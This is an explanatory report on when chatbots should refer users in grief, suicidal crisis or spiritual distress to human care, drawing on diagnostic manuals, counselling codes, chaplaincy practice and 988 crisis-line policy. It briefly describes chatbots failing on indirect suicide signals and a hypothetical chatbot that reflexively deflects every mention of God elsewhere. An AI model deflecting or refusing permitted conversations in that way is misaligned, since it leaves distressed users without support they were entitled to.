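# When conversational AI should refer people to human care in grief, crisis and spiritual distress

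## Grief, crisis, spiritual distress and what it means to refer

People now talk to chatbots about a death in the family, thoughts of suicide or a loss of faith, as they have long talked to priests, doctors, counsellors and telephone crisis lines. A chatbot is a program that converses in text or speech, and today it usually runs on a large language model. Human helpers have rules for when to refer someone, which means directing the person to a named kind of human help, such as a therapist, doctor, chaplain or crisis line. This report covers when a chatbot should do the same.

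People commonly use conversational AI for emotional support. *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults, in which 31% of regular users of language models said they used them for personal and emotional support. That category is broad enough to include help with an ordinary decision. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study with a narrower focus, which found that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. The share was almost half among users in severe psychological distress, so the users most likely to need human help are also more likely than average to seek support from AI.

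### Three kinds of distress

The American Psychiatric Association's *Prolonged Grief Disorder* describes grief as a natural response that usually does not require treatment and fades over time for most people, with occasional flare-ups. Johns Hopkins Guides' *Prolonged Grief Disorder* says that acute grief peaks in the first six months and gives way to "integrated" grief as the person accepts the loss and adapts to it.

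For a minority of bereaved people, grief stays intense and disabling well beyond the usual course. Clinicians call this prolonged grief disorder. The two main diagnostic manuals added it recently, with different thresholds. *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* (Treml, Linde and colleagues, 2024) compares them.

| | DSM-5-TR (American Psychiatric Association) | ICD-11 (World Health Organization) |
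|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | 12 months since the death; 6 for children and adolescents | 6 months of persistent grief |
| Core symptom | Longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them, nearly every day for the last month | Longing or preoccupation, persistent and pervasive |
| Further symptoms | At least 3 of 8, such as numbness, disbelief or intense loneliness | Intense emotional pain, with 10 examples and no fixed number |

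Under both manuals the grief must also impair daily life and clearly exceed what the person's culture or religion would lead one to expect.

Among 1,062 bereaved people in a representative German sample, Treml and colleagues found that 4.7% met the DSM-5-TR criteria for prolonged grief disorder and 5.4% met the ICD-11 criteria. The ICD-11 figure rose to 6.8% when they read the six-month requirement as time since the death instead of duration of symptoms. Eisma (2026), in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, puts the rate in representative samples at 3 to 4%. He attributes much higher estimates partly to studies that rely on volunteers, since the people most affected by a death seem more willing to take part in grief research.

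Suicidal thoughts run on a different clock. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, reserve "mental health crisis" for an acute state that may need urgent help, whereas a disorder is a pattern of symptoms over time. Suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide, comes in degrees. A widely used interview form, the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, has five steps in the version from Columbia University (2026):

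1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up
2. thoughts of killing oneself, without a method
3. thoughts that include a method, without a plan or any intent to act
4. some intent to act, without a specific plan
5. a plan, at least partly worked out, and some intent to carry it out

The first step is passive ideation and the other four are active. It is tempting to read passive as harmless, and that would be a mistake. *What makes a perinatal woman suicidal?* cites a study of 6,200 US adults in which those who had attempted suicide most often reported passive thoughts only. (The study linked thoughts to past attempts, so it can't tell anyone who will make the next one.)

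Whether risk is imminent is a separate judgement about how soon the person might act. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), the guide for counsellors on the US national crisis line, links imminent risk to a very short interval between the person's present state and actions that could kill them. A counsellor may conclude that risk is imminent when someone states both a desire and an intent to die and has the capability to act on it. A high level on the Columbia scale makes that conclusion more likely but does not establish it.

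Spiritual distress is the loosest of the three concepts. Nurses have had it as a formal diagnosis since 1978, and *An integrative review of defining characteristic of the nursing diagnosis “spiritual distress”* gives a recent definition: suffering that comes from an impaired ability to find meaning in life through connection to oneself, other people, the world or a superior being. An atheist can have it. Religious and spiritual struggle is a neighbouring idea, tension or conflict over whatever a person holds sacred, and *Adaptation and Validation of the 14-Item Religious and Spiritual Struggles Scale* lists six forms of it:

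- anger at God, or a feeling that God has punished or abandoned one
- fear of evil forces
- hurt and conflict within a religious community
- guilt over one's own moral failures
- doubt about doctrine or God's existence
- a sense that life has no deeper meaning

Research links these struggles to depression and suicidal ideation, and the best longitudinal evidence indicates that the struggles come first. None of these definitions includes a minimum duration, so a chaplain has no equivalent of the 12-month rule.

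Grief, crisis and spiritual distress can appear together in one conversation. In an invented case, a woman whose husband died four months ago writes to a chatbot at two in the morning that she has stopped praying because nobody was listening, and that she wishes she had died with him. At four months, her grief is too recent to be diagnosed as a disorder under either manual. Her wish to have died is at least the first step on the Columbia scale. Such thoughts are not rare among the bereaved. In the German sample, 3.7% said they often wanted to die to be with the dead person. The only way to know whether her suicidal thinking goes further is to ask her.

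The remark about prayer is the easiest to overlook, but it seems to express the first form of struggle, a feeling that God has abandoned her. A death that shakes a person's faith is a risk factor for prolonged mourning, according to *The Integration of Stressful Life Experiences Scale*. The Columbia form lists religion, along with family and fear of pain, among the things that may hold a person back from suicide. If faith was holding this woman back, it may be holding her back less now than it did in the spring.

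Conversational AI also can't tell grief, crisis and spiritual distress apart by vocabulary. "Life is meaningless without him" is close to a listed symptom of prolonged grief disorder, fits the nursing definition of spiritual distress, and could come from someone who is thinking about suicide.

### The human helpers

Several kinds of people could help her, and they do different work.

- A chaplain gives spiritual and emotional care in a hospital, university, army or similar institution, to people of any faith or none.
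- Clergy, such as priests, rabbis and imams, lead a community of believers. They hold funerals, pray with people and take up questions of doctrine from inside the tradition.
- A counsellor offers talking help with problems such as bereavement. Training and licensing differ a good deal between countries.
- A psychologist assesses and treats mental disorders with psychological methods. For prolonged grief these include forms of cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on patterns of thought and behaviour.
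- A doctor looks for physical causes, prescribes medicines and can arrange hospital care. A family doctor is often the way in to the other services, and a psychiatrist is a doctor who specialises in mental disorders. No drug yet treats grief itself.
- A crisis line talks by phone, chat or text with people in acute distress. At 988 Lifeline the counsellor listens, works out a safety plan with the caller (warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact) and offers a follow-up. Sending emergency services to someone who has not agreed to it is a last resort.

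Each professional here has a scope of practice, the work they are trained and permitted to do. A psychologist has no special authority on whether God abandoned the widow, and few priests can treat a grief disorder. Research on chatbots has mostly covered the medical half of the list. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models and counted only referrals to mental health professionals, general healthcare professionals and helplines. A reply that sent the widow to her priest or to a bereavement group would not have counted as a referral.

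### The kinds of chatbot

- General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do everything from code to holiday plans. Emotional support is one use among many.
- Companion chatbots act as a friend, partner or fictional character, often with an avatar and a long-term memory. Electronic Specifier, in *Four in five young people in the UK have used an AI companion*, names Replika, Character.ai and Nomi as popular ones.
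- Mental health apps exist for psychological support alone. Ash and Therabot are among the examples that the psychiatrist Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, gives in a column (Insel, in *Chatbot Safety*).
- Religious chatbots answer from a scripture or a tradition, sometimes in the voice of a sacred figure.
- Griefbots imitate a particular dead person, using that person's messages or recordings.

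These categories overlap. One underlying model can power all five, and a user can write a paragraph of instructions that turns a general assistant into a companion or an imitation of a dead husband.

### Four possible responses

Whichever product the widow is using, it can respond in one of four ways. It can continue the conversation, asking about her husband or her praying without suggesting that she talk to anyone else. It can continue and add a referral, naming a bereavement group, her priest or a crisis line in its reply. It can make a warm handoff, which means connecting her directly to the next helper so that she doesn't have to find the number and start again with a stranger. Or it can decline the subject, perhaps giving her a phone number. If a human professional broke off like that while the client still needed help and had no other care arranged, it would be abandonment, which counselling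 codes forbid.

The second response ranges from a hotline number pasted above a stock sentence to a reply that first asks whether she is thinking of killing herself and then chooses where to refer her based on her answer.

### Where a referral comes from

The words "please call this number" can reach a user's screen by several routes, and a product may use any or all of them.

The model may write referrals itself. Developers train models on examples and ratings of good replies, and raters mark down a reply that ignores a suicidal message, so the model tends to name a hotline. This tendency varies with the wording of the message. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested five models current in 2025 on more than 2,000 messages. Several handled explicit disclosures fairly reliably, but all were weak on indirect or ambiguous signs of risk and relied on formulaic replies.

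The operator, the company that builds a product on the model, can make referral more or less likely. Its instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message, might require a referral in certain cases or give the model a character to play. Benson and colleagues took descriptions of Character.AI characters, each with more than 100 million chats, and added them before the same disclosures of distress. Referral rates fell substantially, although the sample description they print doesn't mention referral or distress. The widow could get a helpline from a general assistant but no referral from a companion app that runs on the same model.

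A classifier is a separate program that runs alongside the chatbot and scores the conversation for risk. Above some threshold, it makes the app show a banner with a crisis number, whatever the chatbot has written. Insel describes a check of one such system by Slingshot, the company that makes Ash. Out of 20,000 real conversations, a language model judge flagged 800 as high risk, and Ash's classifier had already caught 456 of those. Clinical experts reviewed the other 344 and found that 80 were high risk. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot's own reply had included an appropriate crisis response, so both layers missed three. That is a minimum, because clinicians never saw any conversations the judge overlooked, and the company was studying its own product. But the check does show the benefit of having both layers, since the classifier alone would have missed all 80.

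An app can also put a user in contact with another person by opening a line to a crisis counsellor, having someone book an appointment, or alerting a human when the user seems to be in danger. Insel wants apps to do far more of this because he finds little evidence that hotline pop-ups work. In the only study of uptake he knows of, about a third of users said they would follow through, and the researchers did not verify how many made contact.

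### Under-referral and over-referral

Under-referral means failing to point a person to human help when they need it. If the widow has begun to plan her death and the chatbot offers only sympathy, she may lose her best chance that night of reaching someone who could keep her safe. Her phrasing makes under-referral more likely, because wishing she had died with him is the kind of indirect signal that models handled badly.

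Over-referral is pointing people to human help when they don't need it. Each instance does much less harm than a missed referral, but there can be many more of them. By Eisma's figures, if a chatbot sent every bereaved adult to a grief therapist, about 96 in 100 would not have the disorder that such a therapist treats. Some of them would benefit anyway, because they are depressed or have nobody to talk to. The rest would take up scarce appointments and come away with the suggestion that ordinary mourning is an illness, a worry that Treml and colleagues also raise about setting the diagnostic threshold too low. A less visible harm is that someone who mentions a passing wish to be dead and gets a scripted reply may well not mention it again.

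One reply can make both mistakes. If the widow has no thought of killing herself and receives only a crisis number, the chatbot has treated a common thought among bereaved people as an emergency, and it has failed to mention a priest or chaplain who could have talked with her about the praying. Lowering the threshold for showing a crisis banner would not help her, because it reduces missed emergencies only by adding false alarms. Asking her directly whether she is thinking about suicide might help. The 988 Lifeline requires its counsellors to ask everyone who makes contact about suicide, and recommends doing so within roughly the first five minutes of a call, before any referral.

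## What counselling codes say about competence and referral

A counsellor, psychologist or social worker who heard the same things from the widow would have had a professional code to follow. A code binds the members of the body that issues it, and a member who breaks it can face a complaint and lose their membership. The codes discussed here set out when a helper should refer a person to someone else and what the first helper still owes that person afterwards, though they do not govern chatbots.

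### Which editions are in force

All four of the main American and British codes were under revision or replacement in 2026.

American counsellors work under the 2014 code of the American Counseling Association (ACA, 2014), but a new code is close. *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (NBCC, 2026), from the US board that certifies counsellors, describes a plan to put the final text to ACA's governing board in the fall, and ACA (2026) promised to publish it that season. ACA had announced no new code on its press page by 28 November, so the 2014 edition appears to be still in force. ACA's 2026 draft keeps most of the 2014 rules on referral but renumbers them.

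The American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code took effect in 2003 and was amended in 2010 and 2017. An APA task force was still working from a draft of the next code in August 2026, according to the convention programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*. The National Association of Social Workers (NASW) last revised its code in 2021, and a workgroup is reviewing it again.

The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) replaced the 2018 edition of its ethical framework with the *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026), which became mandatory at midday on 3 November 2026, according to BACP's *Preparing for the 2026 Ethical Framework*. Any assessment of a chatbot against the BACP code in force before then used an earlier edition.

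| Duty | ACA | APA | NASW | BACP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work within one's competence | C.2.a | 2.01 | 1.04 | 2.1(a), 4.1 |
| Refer when competence runs out | A.11.a | 2.01(b) | 1.16(a) | No clause |
| End or transfer care properly | A.11.c, A.11.d | 10.10 | 1.16(b), 1.17 | 4.5 |
| Do not abandon a client | A.12 | 3.12 and 10.10(c), without the word | 1.17(b) | 4.5(d), without the word |
| Emergencies outside one's competence | No clause | 2.02 | No clause | No clause |
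| Disclose to prevent serious harm | B.2.a | 4.05(b) | 1.07(c) | 2.4(c), 3.3 |
| Do not refer because of one's own values | A.11.b | Only a ban on unfair discrimination, 3.01 | Only a ban on discrimination, 4.02 | Only a ban on unlawful discrimination, 4.4(b) |

### Competence and the reasons to refer

Under C.2.a of the ACA code, counsellors practise only within the limits of their competence, which depends on their education, training, supervised experience and credentials. If they lack the competence to help someone, A.11.a requires them not to start or continue counselling and to suggest suitable alternatives. They also have to know what the alternatives are, such as a local bereavement service, so recognising their own limits isn't enough to meet this standard.

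The APA code treats knowledge of a client's religion as part of competence. Where that knowledge is essential to effective work, Standard 2.01(b) requires psychologists to get the training or supervision they need, or to refer the client. If the widow can no longer pray because of what her church taught her about death, a psychologist who doesn't know that church needs to learn about its teaching before treating her silence as a symptom.

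Under NASW standard 1.16(a), social workers should refer a client who needs another professional's expertise. They should also refer, whatever their qualifications, when their own work isn't effective or isn't making reasonable progress. This second reason applies fairly well to chatbots. Suppose the widow has talked to the same app every night for four months and feels no better. By the social workers' standard, the app ought to raise the idea of other help, even if no single message was alarming.

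The British framework offers surprisingly little guidance on referral, and no rule on when a chatbot should refer someone. Point 13 of BACP's *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions* (2018) listed referral, consultation and second opinions as things that professional standards might call for. The 2026 edition requires members to be competent and to discuss their competence with a supervisor, but has no clause on referring clients. Its closest provision is a principle of transparency, under which members make people aware of alternatives that may be available. It would be unreasonable to read this gap as permission to continue regardless, since a member who isn't competent to help has few options other than referral.

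Competence is harder to define for a chatbot. BACP's *Ethical Framework 2026 Glossary of Terms* (2026) defines it as enough knowledge and skill to meet the fundamental standards for the service, and one could test a chatbot for that. But the framework itself also requires appropriate qualifications, training and experience (4.1(a)), and ACA's definition relies on credentials and supervised practice. A model that writes an excellent paragraph about grief therapy has shown some knowledge, but not the ability to treat a bereaved person for sixteen weeks, notice when the treatment is going wrong, and change course.

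Under A.10.b of the ACA code, counsellors may not take a commission or any other payment for referring a client, and A.10.a limits when they may refer clients from an employer's service to their own private practice. A chatbot that steered distressed users to its operator's paid therapy service without mentioning other options would run against the spirit of both rules. Most chatbot "referrals" are what Counselling Tutor's *Referrals in Counselling for Beginners*, from a British training provider, calls "signposting", which means giving someone information about a service. It describes a proper referral procedure, by contrast, as a seamless journey from one professional helper to another.

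### Why the ban on abandonment limits referral

The competence rules alone would favour referring people at the first sign of difficulty, but the ban on abandonment discourages referring them too readily. Under A.12 of the ACA code, counsellors do not abandon or neglect clients, and they help arrange further treatment, when necessary, during holidays or illness and after counselling ends.

Under A.11.c, a counsellor should end the relationship when the client no longer needs help, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by continued counselling. A counsellor may also stop if the client, or someone close to the client, puts them in danger, or if the client doesn't pay. In all these cases, the counsellor offers a conversation about the ending and recommends other providers where necessary. When a client is transferred, A.11.d requires the counsellor to complete the clinical and administrative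 steps and keep communication open with both the client and the new practitioner.

The other codes set similar expectations. Under NASW's 1.17(b), social workers should take reasonable steps to avoid abandoning clients who still need services, and should withdraw suddenly only in unusual circumstances. The APA code dropped the word "abandon" after its 1992 edition, but 10.10(c) still requires psychologists to prepare a client for the end of therapy and suggest alternatives where appropriate. Under BACP's 4.5, which also covers notice of endings, members should limit the harm and disruption from unplanned ones.

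Referring a client elsewhere can itself be a form of abandonment. Kaplan (2014), then ACA's chief professional officer, sets out the association's view that referral and termination are a last resort. He reasons that a client may be harmed if the counsellor turns away just as the most sensitive subject comes up. If the widow tells someone, perhaps for the first time, that she wishes she had died, and is immediately given the name of another service, she may reasonably conclude that she said something unacceptable.

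Suppose she had been seeing a careers counsellor about going back to work, and said it in their third session. The counsellor isn't trained to treat a grief disorder or suicidal thinking, so the competence rules forbid attempting it, but the abandonment rule also forbids politely explaining this and ending the session. The counsellor has to stay with her long enough to learn how much danger she is in, help her find somebody suitable, pass on what that person needs to know with her consent, and remain in touch until the new care has started. The codes don't prohibit continuing the careers counselling in the meantime.

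The ACA code is harsh when a client refuses to see anyone else. Under the last sentence of A.11.a, counsellors who lack competence must discontinue the relationship if the client declines the suggested referrals, and the 2026 draft keeps this rule. Taken literally, a counsellor would stop seeing a bereaved woman because she didn't want to ring a stranger. A.12 and the rules on endings make it unlikely that this means immediately, but the code gives no timetable, and two conscientious counsellors could end the relationship weeks apart. NASW's wording is a better guide for this case because it starts from the client's continuing need. The question will probably come up often for chatbots, since a user can decline a referral in a few words and keep typing.

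### Referring someone because of the helper's values

Counsellors can also use competence as a pretext for referral. A counsellor who disapproves of a client may sincerely say that someone else would do a better job. *Ward v. Wilbanks* is the American case that tested this.

In 2009, Julea Ward was training as a school counsellor at Eastern Michigan University when its clinic assigned her a client who wanted help with depression and with a same-sex relationship. Before meeting him, she asked to refer him to another student because she believed on religious grounds that homosexual conduct was immoral. The university told her that this breached the ACA code and offered her remedial training. She refused, and after hearings the university dismissed her from the programme. She then sued, claiming that it had violated her rights to free speech and free exercise of religion.

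Ward argued that she was following the code, because it required counsellors to step aside when they were unable to help and she was unable to help this man. Kaplan, who gave expert evidence for ACA, answered that the code covered counsellors who were unable to help, not those who were unwilling. On Kaplan's reading, a counsellor with no training in eating disorders should refer a client who has one, but a counsellor whose values clash with a client's should get supervision and learn to work with that client. Ward's lawyers also argued that she had no client to abandon, since she and the man never met. Kaplan replied that a legal handbook published by ACA defines a client as anyone who seeks advice or counselling. Under that definition, the widow would have become a client when she sent her first message.

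In July 2010 the federal district court ruled for the university and adopted much of Kaplan's reasoning. In January 2012 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling and sent the case back for trial, because a jury could find that the university had used its referral rule as a pretext for punishing Ward's religious views. The appeal judges saw some merit in her explanation that she had asked to refer the client to avoid imposing her values on him. The parties settled later that year, so no final judgment established that a university may expel a student for a referral like Ward's.

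An exception in the 2005 code weakened the university's position. It let counsellors refer terminally ill clients who wanted to explore hastening their deaths, if helping them would violate the counsellor's own values. Kaplan called this the exception that proves the rule, which is not very convincing, since the exception made some values-based referrals acceptable. The 2014 code dropped it and, in A.11.b, explicitly banned referring current or prospective clients solely because of the counsellor's own values, attitudes, beliefs or behaviours. In Counseling Today's *A living document of ethical guidance* (2014), Kaplan described the new edition as completing a shift from the counsellor's needs to the client's.

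There is still a decent argument for Ward's position, since a client may be better off with a willing counsellor than with a reluctant one who has had extra training. But the client learns that his relationship was the reason for the transfer, and in a small town there may be no other counsellor. The ACA's rule gives more weight to these harms, which seems right for a person who arrives depressed.

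A developer may have commercial reasons to keep its chatbot away from some subjects. Suppose a company finds religion and death awkward and has its chatbot refer every user who mentions God to "a faith leader". The company's motive is commercial rather than religious, but its decision ignores the user's needs. The referral therefore resembles a values-based one more than a competence-based one, even if the chatbot's message is about the limits of AI.

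### Emergencies and confidentiality

Only the APA code has a rule for helping in emergencies without the necessary training. Under 2.02, psychologists may step in, but don't have to, when no other mental health service is available, so that the person doesn't go without. They stop when the emergency is over or suitable services become available. Often another service is available, even at two in the morning, because a crisis line is open. The rule fits better when the person has tried the line and couldn't get through.

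All four codes let a professional break confidentiality to prevent serious harm, at different thresholds. ACA once required "clear and imminent danger". The 2005 code changed this to "serious and foreseeable harm", as Kaplan noted in an interview with Michael Kocet, who chaired the revision. B.2.a of the 2014 edition keeps the phrase. The change matters because harm can be foreseeable weeks before it happens. NASW's 1.07(c) is stricter. It requires that the harm be serious, foreseeable and imminent, and limits what a social worker reveals to the minimum necessary. APA's 4.05(b) allows disclosure without consent where the law permits it, to protect the client or others from harm.

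BACP's new rule on serious harm is tied more closely to the law than its old one. Points 9 and 10 of the 2018 framework let members override a client's wishes in exceptional circumstances to prevent serious harm, while respecting as much of those wishes as they could. Under 2.4(c) of the 2026 framework, members share information if they believe someone is at risk of immediate serious harm, in line with their legal obligations and their own policies. The new framework names suicide risk in 3.3, which requires members to know the law both where they practise and where the client lives. That requirement would be hard to meet for an app with users in fifty countries.

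Nothing the widow has written so far would meet any of these thresholds for telling someone else about her, though her answer to a direct question about suicide could.

### When to involve a religious leader

The most specific guidance on faith is a list of fourteen competencies from the Association for Spiritual, Ethical, and Religious Values in Counseling, a division of ACA, which endorsed the list in 2009. The fifth competency is that counsellors can identify the limits of their understanding of a client's spiritual or religious perspective, and know religious and spiritual resources, including leaders, that they can consult or refer clients to.

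A counsellor who is puzzled by the widow's remark about prayer might consult a priest by asking, without naming her, what her tradition teaches about anger at God, and then continue the conversation with her. Or the counsellor might refer her by suggesting that she talk to the priest herself. The competencies don't specify when to consult and when to refer. A sensible division is to leave doctrine, ritual and absolution to clergy while the counsellor keeps working with her grief.

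Other items on the list apply before any referral. Counsellors examine their own beliefs about religion and how these affect their work (items 3 and 4). They respond with acceptance and sensitivity to what clients say about faith (item 7), and they try to understand the client's spiritual perspective during the first assessment (item 10). When they diagnose, they recognise that this perspective can improve well-being, contribute to the client's problems or worsen symptoms (item 11).

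The last of those is a reason not to send every religious person straight to their congregation. Some of the struggles described earlier come from hurt within a religious community, and the priest may have been involved. ACA's general rule on support networks, A.1.d, has counsellors consider involving religious leaders, family and friends when appropriate, with the client's consent. The 2026 draft tightens this by having counsellors consider whether those people support the client's welfare. Under either version, the priest joins the people helping her, and the counsellor stays involved.

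### What the professional bodies have said about AI

Most of the codes' rules on AI concern professionals who use it. BACP's 2.1(e) requires members to assess the risk of any AI tool before using it, to be competent with it, to be open with clients about it, and to get informed consent before entering a client's personal data. Members may not hand their decisions over to the tool, and they remain responsible for what they do on its advice. Under the glossary, "service users" could include people who reach a member's services through AI or digital tools, and all service users are entitled to the standards of the framework. So a BACP member who offers clients a chatbot between sessions would seem to owe those clients the same standard of care when they use it. However, the glossary is non-binding, and a technology company that employs no BACP members has no obligations under it.

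ACA's draft code requires counsellors to tell clients if they use AI for records. Lynn Linde, ACA's chief of professional practice, told NBCC that separate guidelines would cover AI because they are easier to update than the code. An NASW workgroup also recommended supplementary guidance on AI, after a survey of 1,179 social workers between October 2025 and February 2026. NASW's *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits* reports that most respondents wanted clearer ethical guidelines, stronger protection for clients and more training.

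Professional bodies have mostly issued warnings about chatbots that talk to the public with no professional present. An APA health advisory of November 2025 told people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy. The Guardian's *‘Sliding into an abyss’* (2025) quotes BACP's director of professional standards as saying that two-thirds of its members were concerned about AI therapy. Three Irish bodies, which together represent 14,300 mental health professionals, went furthest by calling for an immediate ban in IACP's *Healthcare bodies demand immediate ban on AI ‘therapy’* (2026). Members of these bodies compete with the chatbots, and a survey of their worries shows only what they think. The warnings also offer little help with the widow, who is already typing to an app that has to answer her, whether or not it should be offering therapy.

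### Duties that can be checked in a conversation

The codes yield seven duties that someone could check by reading a transcript. The seven don't include breaking confidentiality, because disclosure to a third party would happen outside the conversation.

1. Know one's limits (ACA C.2.a, APA 2.01, NASW 1.04, BACP 4.1). A chatbot fails if it presents itself as a therapist or priest, or sets out to treat a disorder on its own.
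2. Assess danger. The codes imply this more than they state it, since nobody can judge whether harm is foreseeable without finding out what the person is thinking of doing. For the widow, it means a direct question about suicide.
3. Refer to a suitable destination (ACA A.11.a, NASW 1.16(a)). A crisis number doesn't address her trouble with prayer, and a priest alone isn't enough if she has a plan to kill herself.
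4. Keep supporting the person until other care is in place (ACA A.12, NASW 1.17(b)). Having named a service, the chatbot goes on responding to what she writes, including when she says she won't call.
5. Follow up. ACA's A.11.d requires open communication with the client and the new practitioner during a transfer, and NASW's 1.16(b) an orderly transfer of responsibility. Neither expressly requires a later check that the client arrived, so this duty has the weakest basis of the seven. The chatbot's version would be to ask her, the next time she writes, whether she got through to anyone.
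6. Do not diagnose outside one's competence. Under APA's 9.01, psychologists generally give an opinion on someone's psychological characteristics only after an adequate examination. A chatbot that told the widow she had prolonged grief disorder would break this rule, and four months after the death it would also be wrong.
7. Do not impose values (ACA A.4.b, A.11.b). Telling her that her anger at God is a sin would fail, and so would telling her that there is no God to be angry with. Sending her elsewhere merely because she brought up religion fails too.

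## How chaplains, crisis lines and first aiders decide to refer, and which standard fits a chatbot

The counselling codes require a referral when a person's needs exceed the helper's competence, but leave the helper to notice when that happens. Hospitals, crisis lines and first-aid courses can't rely as much on professional judgement, because many of the people who must notice the need for referral are nurses, volunteers or friends, so they use set questions and thresholds. A developer could copy these into a chatbot fairly easily, but would find it harder to reproduce the support that accompanies them, such as a supervisor, a second visit or an ambulance.

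### Hospital chaplains

Hospitals don't have enough chaplains to see everyone, so other staff handle ordinary spiritual needs and pass the difficult ones to a specialist. *SPIRIT*, a design framework for spiritual care technology (Smith, Bezabih and colleagues, 2026), sets out the usual steps. A clinician takes the patient's spiritual history, assesses current needs and refers the patient to a board-certified chaplain, or to a spiritual care provider in the community if the patient isn't in hospital. A plan of care follows, and staff keep checking whether it helps.

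Kestenbaum, Gilchrist and Dunlop (2025), in *Palliative Care Spiritual Assessment and Goals-of-Care Discussions in the Neurocritical Care Unit*, separate screening, which any clinician can do in a minute, from assessment, which is the chaplain's job. They recommend four screening tools:

- A rating of spiritual pain from 0 to 10, meaning "pain deep in your soul/being that is not physical". A score of 3 or more brings a chaplain.
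- "Are you at peace?" The article prints "yes" as the answer that brings a chaplain, presumably a slip for "no".
- A question about whether the patient has spiritual or religious practices that matter to them. "Yes" brings a chaplain.
- The Rush Protocol, a short decision tree.

They like these tools partly because a busy nurse can apply a threshold without much deliberation. But they give no figures for how many distressed patients each tool misses or how many contented ones it flags, so a 3 on the pain scale shouldn't be trusted as much as a blood test. The question about practices could easily miss the widow, who has stopped praying and might truthfully answer no.

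In one example, a patient, Mrs A, was recovering from a bleed around the brain. A nurse screened her with the Rush Protocol, and a social worker took a spiritual history from her husband, who asked for guided meditation and prayers. The chaplain visited because of that information and began by asking how things were going that day. Mrs A couldn't understand why this had happened in the same year her sister died. The chaplain offered no explanation, restated what she had said, treated her confusion as normal, and prayed with her when she asked. Before leaving, the chaplain told the couple roughly when to expect another visit and how to page someone sooner, then briefed the nurse and the social worker.

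The needs in the PC-7, an assessment model for palliative care, come closest to a list of reasons to call a chaplain. They cover the search for meaning in suffering, integrity and legacy, relationships, fear of dying, decisions about treatment, and religious or spiritual struggle. HealthCare Chaplaincy's *What is Quality Spiritual Care in Health Care* (2021) sets a broader expectation that every client be offered a conversation about religious or spiritual concerns. It also proposes measuring how many referrals the chaplaincy answers on time.

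Sometimes a chaplain helps most by advising someone else. In another case from Kestenbaum and colleagues, a man was unresponsive after a stroke, and his wife answered most of the doctors' questions with "God's will". The chaplain couldn't attend the family meeting but coached the doctors to ask her what she meant by such phrases. Some families who say "in God's hands" don't want resuscitation, while others want it because they see the doctors as God's instruments. A chatbot could likewise ask the widow what she means when she says nobody is listening.

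There is much less guidance on referral by chaplains than on referral to them. Kestenbaum and colleagues set thresholds for calling a chaplain but none for when the chaplain should call a psychiatrist, and HealthCare Chaplaincy's indicators don't cover this either. This gap is tolerable in a hospital because doctors read the record that chaplains write in. But no doctor reads a chatbot's conversations about God, and spiritual struggles often occur alongside suicidal thoughts.

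### Crisis counsellors

Crisis counsellors deal with danger first. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires them to cover two questions in every conversation: whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors may use their own words. According to the Lifeline's guide to the policy, asking about the past few days lets people who aren't ready to discuss tonight talk about earlier days first.

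The answers determine what the counsellor does next:

1. If the person reports suicidal thoughts, the counsellor assesses their desire to die, their intent, their capability, and the "buffers" that hold them back.
2. If the person has harmed themselves today, the counsellor finds out whether an attempt is in progress, for example whether they have already taken pills.
3. If there is an attempt in progress or an imminent risk, the counsellor works with the person to find the least invasive step that would keep them safe. A relative might remove the pills or stay nearby, a mobile crisis team might visit, or the person might agree to go to hospital.
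4. If the person can't or won't take part in securing their own safety, or an attempt is already under way, the counsellor must send emergency services, with or without consent.

Some local services also grade risk. Under Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures*, suicidal thoughts without a plan count as low risk, a plan without immediate intent as moderate, and an attempt that is under way or likely soon as high.

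A supervisor has to be available to support the counsellor whenever the centre is open. Staff review every dispatch of emergency services, ideally within 72 hours, to see whether a gentler response would have worked. The centre also has to confirm that the responders reached the person.

Crisis lines rarely send emergency services, but they often do when a counsellor judges the risk to be imminent. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, analysed reports from 988 centres covering nearly two million calls over four financial years. Counsellors sent emergency services in response to 2.0% of all calls. In imminent-risk calls, they did so with the caller's agreement about a quarter of the time, and without it about another quarter. Practice also varies between centres. In an older sample from 2007, the rate ranged from 0.5% of calls at one centre to 8.5% at another,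 though some centres may have had more callers in acute danger.

The power to send police keeps some people away. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults in which 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement and 40% worried that they would be forced into hospital. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all interventions without consent. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the current policy had dropped the phrase "active rescue" but wasn't very different in practice.

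But critics who want to abolish involuntary dispatch need to explain how crisis lines would help callers who have already begun a suicide attempt. Researchers who monitored calls to 13 crisis centres in 2003 and 2004 found that counsellors had sent help in only 6 of 33 suicide attempts in progress. That record led to the Lifeline's rules on imminent risk.

### Mental health first aid

Mental health first aid is meant to be given by people with no clinical role. *Offering mental health first aid to a person with depression* (Bond, Cottrill and colleagues, 2019) uses a definition modelled on physical first aid, in which a member of the public helps until professional help arrives or the crisis resolves.

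The guidelines were written using the Delphi method, in which experts vote on statements over several rounds and see how the others voted. One panel had 36 members, nearly all of whom had experienced depression, and the other had 17 professionals. A statement passed only if at least 80% of each panel rated it essential or important, and statements that narrowly missed got a second vote. The panels rated 352 statements and accepted 183. Ross, Kelly and Jorm (2014) used the same method in *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*.

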